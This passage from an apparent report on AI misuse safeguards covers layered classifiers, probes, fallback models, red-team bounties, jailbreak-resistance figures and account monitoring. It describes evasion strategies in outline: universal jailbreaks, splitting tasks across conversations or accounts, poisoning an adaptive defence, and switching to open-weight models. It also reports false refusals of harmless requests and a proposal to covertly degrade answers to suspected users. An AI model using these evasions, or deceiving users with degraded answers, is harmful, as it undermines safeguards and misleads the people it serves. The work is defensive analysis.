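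Updating can also reduce false refusals. The original Sangfor classifier caught 97% of harmful requests framed as role-play but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. After the update, it caught about 98% of the harmful requests and blocked fewer than 2% of the harmless ones.

These results come from real customer traffic, but they do not show how the updated classifier performs against people trying to evade it. The system also handles only single exchanges, so it would miss a harmful task spread over a conversation.

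Le and colleagues tested an updating defence against adaptive attacks. In their defence, a model reads each completed exchange, judges whether it was harmful, and if so writes a rule to guide later responses. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, this reduced the success rate of X-Teaming from 50% to 8% and of AutoDAN-Turbo from 98% to 18%. In one run of 100 harmful aims, AutoDAN-Turbo achieved 98 without the defence and 10 with it. The median number of tries needed for a success rose from 3 to 11.5, so a limit of 11 tries per aim would have stopped five of the ten remaining successes.

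Continued learning made the defence more effective. In a separate test on GLM-5.2, X-Teaming succeeded on 23% of aims without the defence, 13% when the researchers stopped adding rules after the first 100 aims, and 9% when they kept adding them.

A set of 14 rules learned from harmful tasks also raised the refusal rate for similar but harmless tasks from 0% to 5%. Some legitimate tasks included a step that looked suspicious, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judging model marked these tasks as harmful, and the resulting rules then blocked similar legitimate tasks.

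Le and colleagues expect the defence to be weaker against attacks very unlike earlier ones. Their attack programs also had access only to the model's responses, not its rules. Someone who understood the system might try to corrupt it by feeding it misleading examples, which is one reason Ming and colleagues still require a person to confirm each threat.

An update also can't undo the harm from attacks that have already succeeded. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours are counted from when staff start to confirm a threat, not from when someone first exploits it. The system's automatic search for unfamiliar kinds of harm alerts staff only after it has found at least 30 similar conversations. That may be soon enough for gambling advice, one of the threats in the study, but Peng and colleagues caution that rapid updating may be inadequate where a single answer could directly cause serious harm.

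## Evidence from deployed AI systems

Anthropic has published measurements of two generations of classifiers that guard its Claude models against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first generation, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier read the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off midway. Anthropic trained both classifiers on artificial examples based on a "constitution" it wrote, which listed the kinds of content to allow and to block. Anthropic could cover a new threat by revising this list.

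The input classifier partly served to protect the output classifier. An attacker could ask for the answer in a disguised form, but that made the request look suspicious. Evading the output classifier therefore made it harder to evade the input classifier, so the two were harder to beat one at a time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system needed 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of customers' requests, and that this limited its practical use.

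Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic also found attacks that got past both classifiers. Each classifier checked only half of the exchange, so it could miss harm that was clear only from the question and answer together. The researchers replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer in the context of the question. Testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, even though the stack had one fewer layer.

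Attacks that got past both old classifiers also made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a multiple-choice test of advanced science fell from 74% to 49% with one such attack and to 32% with another. Guessing would score about 25%. Nikolić and colleagues had measured this kind of loss only for jailbreaks that overcame a model's own refusals. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a persistent attacker could find one that degrades the answers less.

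### Passing suspicion from one detector to the next

The exchange classifier cost half as much again to run as the pair it replaced. Anthropic's production version, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, saves money by using an external classifier on only a few exchanges. A probe, which reads the main model's internal activity at almost no cost, scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

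final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining two detectors' scores resembles the running total of suspicion described earlier. Harmless exchanges seldom score high on both detectors, so a developer can set a lower threshold for the combined score than for either score alone without refusing more honest users.

The combination works partly because the detectors differ. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests, the scores of the probe and an external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. Adding the probe to a classifier stopped more attacks than adding a second classifier, and used less compute. Yang's rule layer had a similar advantage over a fourth AI judge. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to compare the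 pairs, which inflates the results somewhat, but the pair with the probe did almost as well with equal weights.

The second detector examines only the exchanges that the first one flags, so this arrangement is not a stack in the sense used so far. Its misses add up and its false refusals multiply, which is the reverse of an ordinary stack. If the probe fails to flag 2% of harmful exchanges and the second stage misses 5% of those it receives, together they miss 6.9%. Two ordinary layers with the same miss rates and independent failures would miss only 0.1%.

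Anthropic can accept this because it gives the probe a low threshold for flagging exchanges. The probe sends about 110 exchanges to the second stage for every one the system refuses, so few harmful exchanges should get past the probe. The second stage then clears nearly all the harmless ones. The main model's own refusals are still a separate barrier.

Anthropic paid testers to look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of harmful requests. The testers had eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

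| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Customers' requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage, without a probe | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and easy to verify. The improvement in false refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the production version's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the first-generation system's rate in their own tests was only 0.073%.

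The improvement in security is the least certain. At the first generation's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The main model, the target questions and the payments to testers also changed between some of the tests.

Testers found four universal jailbreaks in the first generation, after an average of 27 hours each, and one in the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They spent about 1,736 hours on the production version without finding any. They also found none in the two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty programme found at least one there, using automated tools and considerable effort. A failed search by one group of testers is therefore weak evidence that no universal jailbreak exists.

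### Sending suspicious requests to a weaker model

A user whose harmless request is refused normally gets no answer. Anthropic reduced this problem when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. If a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

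A false alarm inconveniences the user less when a weaker model answers than when the request is refused, so the developer can tolerate more false alarms. Anthropic initially sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. Refusing them instead would have been hard to justify. The fallback also gives an attacker little reason to prefer Fable 5. Anthropic reports that with the classifiers working, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

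Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a brief initial test. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used automated attacks to pursue 7,826 harmful aims. Both models resisted most attacks and almost all simple disguises, and most of the attacks that succeeded adapted to the model's answers.

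Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 because Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model from everyone until 1 July.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it argues that the bypass got past only this margin. Food producers leave a similar margin when they aim for a ψ of 2 instead of 1.

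Anthropic has an interest in calling the bypass minor, but other researchers can check its comparison by giving the same tasks to the other models. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though this is weak evidence that it would block modified versions.

The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In August, by contrast, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Either a more accurate classifier or a more lenient one could produce this drop.

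The dispute over the Amazon bypass led Anthropic to propose a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover or obtain it. A jailbreak that gives help already available from weaker models would score low on the first criterion.

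### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes layered safeguards that can change how the main model behaves when they detect possible misuse. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model trained to reason about safety compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, detectors also monitor the main model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another check determines whether it is harmful.

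Accounts that repeatedly look suspicious can face stricter refusal rules in the main model, closer monitoring or a ban. Vetted biology organisations and security researchers can apply for looser limits, though monitoring continues. How a borderline question about a virus is treated can therefore depend on who asks it. This should help vaccine researchers who would otherwise face most of the false refusals, if they can get vetted.

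OpenAI trains the main model's biological refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. The aim is sensible, but Knight and Leveson's students also worked separately and still made mistakes on the same inputs. Only a test like Yang's could show whether separate training worked.

OpenAI reports that Astra's own refusals stopped 97.3% of one set of high-risk biological jailbreaks, compared with 5.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI's attack programs generated the prompts to defeat earlier models. However, half of the prompts came from a program not used in Astra's training, so memorising the training attacks cannot explain the whole result.

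SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested a version of Astra with its safeguards in place.

| Requests in SecureBio's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Should be refused, and was | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless, and was allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra failed to refuse about half as large a share of dangerous requests as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it blocked nearly five times as large a share of harmless ones. SecureBio had noted of the earlier model that answers counted as failures can vary greatly in risk, so some of the answers to the 17% of dangerous requests that were not refused may have given little useful help.

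OpenAI is more concerned about a long series of harmful answers than about a single one. It expects that a novice trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with problems at many steps. If someone needs 20 such answers and each attempt has a one in ten chance of getting past the safeguards, they would need 200 attempts on average. The 180 failed attempts would leave a record of blocked requests. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the same technique works for all 20 answers, so testers concentrate on finding universal jailbreaks.

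The expectation about novices is still a hypothesis, as OpenAI acknowledges. If a few good answers were enough to enable biological misuse, it would be more like *E. coli* O157:H7, which can cause illness from a small number of cells, than like staphylococci, which usually have to multiply in food before they produce enough toxin to make someone ill.

Four private companies tested Astra for jailbreaks, and none found any that met OpenAI's criteria for being serious. The testers could see which layer of safeguards had blocked them, information an attacker needs to defeat the layers one at a time. OpenAI's own automated search had more access, including to the model's private reasoning and the internal safety rules. It found new jailbreaks that got the model to help exploit software, and OpenAI then added protections against them. One part of this search used about 200,000 hours of high-end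 processor time just to run the model under attack.

### How long experts need

AISI has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that it found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Using these jailbreaks, AISI's experts could get prohibited information almost as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards.

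The time needed to jailbreak a system had risen in some cases. For one leading system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly available jailbreak for biological misuse. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would take much longer.

These are two selected systems, so they do not show how fast safeguards in general are improving. AISI found that simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. It attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. In a separate competition with human attackers, more capable models were hardly more resistant than less capable ones.

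A system can also be strong against one kind of misuse and weak against another. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Companies often build extra layers for biology alone, partly because it causes the greatest concern and partly because, AISI thinks, such requests are easier to block without affecting legitimate work. A single security figure for a whole product can hide this difference, much as a single log reduction for salami would hide the difference between *Listeria* and *E. coli*.

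*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, compares AI models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Its fuller account of the tests, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests used a set of common attacks, and FAR.AI warns that a model that withstands them may still be insecure.

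According to Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's documentation, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of tests on GPT-5.6 up to its launch in July 2026, some of them within hours. AISI's testers had extensive inside access that ordinary customers lack, and OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, adds protections and tests again. FAR.AI's result is compatible with AISI's, but taken alone it would make the model seem much harder to break than AISI's would.

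Automation may make expert hours a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI introduced a program that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a program exists, an attacker mainly needs computing power and access to the target, so a defender can still make attacks harder by limiting attempts. Anthropic's first-generation tests found about one high-risk vulnerability per 53,000 attempts. If the developer closed each account after 100 attempts, an attacker with the same success rate would need more than 500 accounts to find one.

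Time to discovery also overstates the protection once a jailbreak is public. The first person may need seven hours to find it, but until the developer blocks it, anyone else can copy it in minutes. Resistant bacteria have to pass their mutation to descendants, whereas an attacker can post a jailbreak for thousands of strangers to use.

### How people adapt outside the laboratory

As soon as chatbots became popular, people began rewording requests to get past safeguards and sharing what worked. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an early overview for the research organisation GovAI, notes that users jailbroke GPT-4 within 24 hours of its release, although OpenAI had spent six months on safety work. Developers blocked the jailbreaks they learned of, and users posted new ones on public websites.

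Less public detail is available about people who divide a task. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine permissible steps across conversations, accounts, products and tools, as well as people who take over a trusted user's account. OpenAI plans for these dangers, but the threat model does not estimate how often each occurs. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distil Claude. Distillation requires a large number of answers, and each request can look ordinary, so the pattern may be visible only across many requests.

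The table sets out which safeguards could detect each kind of adaptation.

| What the person does | What could detect it |
|---|---|
| Rewords a blocked request | The main model and the classifiers; account monitoring can also notice repeated blocks |
| Divides a task within one conversation | A classifier that reads the whole conversation |
| Divides it among conversations | Account monitoring, if the developer keeps the records |
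| Divides it among accounts | Identity checks, or monitoring that can link the accounts |
| Uses several companies' models | Companies that share information |
| Runs an open-weight model privately | None of the developer's safeguards |

Each step down the table requires the developer to know more about its customers. For this reason, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. It promises not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looks at it. An attacker could still spread the work over more than a month.

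Developers also sell model access to other companies, whose customers use the model through an app. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each end user's requests. Without one, OpenAI may see only that some user of a popular app is asking worrying questions, and banning the app would cut off all its other users.

A ban alerts the attacker, who can start again with a new account. The Frontier Model Forum lists an experimental alternative in which the system secretly slows down a suspicious user or gives less useful answers. The attacker might then keep working without noticing the change, and learn nothing from the failure. But if the suspicion were mistaken, the system would by design mislead an honest scientist, who might act on a wrong answer. Few laboratories would want to rely on a system that could do this.

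Sharing information about misuse could help when someone moves from one AI company's models to another's. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. But companies can share only what they have noticed, and someone who splits a project among three of them may never look suspicious to any of them.

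### Switching to an open-weight model

Someone who switches to an open-weight model bypasses the layers of safeguards around a hosted one. Removing the model's own refusals is also cheap. Clifford cites a study in which researchers did this to several Llama models for less than $200. The developer cannot ban the user or fix a weakness in copies already downloaded. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

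An attacker who switches from a closed model to an open one loses more capability the further open models lag behind. In 2026, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Even perfect layered safeguards on the best closed model would therefore have kept a given level of cyber ability from most attackers for only about half a year, unless the developers of open models found a way to withhold it.

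They may be able to withhold some of it by filtering the training data. AISI tested this in October 2026 on open-weight models that work with proteins. Filtering removed the targeted abilities and left others intact, but its effects did not necessarily survive further training. This is less encouraging than O'Brien and colleagues' result with language models, and suggests that developers may have to test filtering separately for each kind of model.

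Switching between models also makes it harder to judge whether bans prevent misuse. If a company bans an account and sees no further misuse, it can't tell from its records whether the person gave up or is now running a downloaded model.

### Buying time or stopping the few

Developers do not claim that their layers will stop everyone. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can find and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. OpenAI describes its refusals, blocks and bans as friction. AISI makes a related argument about society as a whole, that strong safeguards on the most capable models create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can use a new ability before attackers get it cheaply. For example, selected companies can use the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos 5 to look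 for and repair vulnerabilities, while the public version of the model withholds the same help.

Critics focus on the damage that one person could do. Clifford argues that if future models become powerful enough, a single act of misuse, such as building a biological weapon, could be catastrophic. On this view, the number of people that safeguards deter matters less than who remains undeterred, and models that dangerous should perhaps stay unreleased until safeguards are more reliable.

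Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model and the safeguards deter 99% of them. If the misuse is petty fraud and the ten who remain are no more active than the others, the harm also falls by 99%. But those ten probably have more skill, money or patience than the people who gave up, just as the requests that get past a first classifier are the hard cases. If those ten would have caused half of all the harm, deterring the other 990 only halves it.

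Developers can reply that the most skilled attackers also need the model least. This argument was strong when models mainly helped novices do what experts could already do. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological risk still concerns a novice with a known pathogen, and safeguards that slow an attacker down may well stop one who needs guidance at every step.

The reply weakens as models improve. OpenAI is preparing for a "Critical" threshold, at which a model could help an expert create a new pathogen, and says that Astra has already reached the equivalent level in cybersecurity. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Experts and well-resourced attackers, whom friction deters least, may therefore soon be among those with the most to gain from getting past it.

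Testers have measured how long experts take to find jailbreaks, how many harmless requests a stack of safeguards blocks and how much computing it uses. These published measurements do not establish that the layers deter most would-be attackers, because nobody knows how many people considered misuse and gave up. The tests better support the claim that a few determined people will get through, but they do not show how many such people exist or whether they could use the answers to cause real harm.

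OpenAI evaluates its monitors on difficult cases from real traffic, conversations found by its investigators and artificial examples of behaviour it has not seen in practice. These tests leave out misuse that nobody has found or imagined, so they don't measure how much misuse the monitors miss. A developer could estimate this better by having testers misuse the product from ordinary-looking accounts, without warning the monitoring team, and counting how many are caught, much as food laboratories contaminate a cheese on purpose. The result would still depend on how well the testers imitated real attackers.
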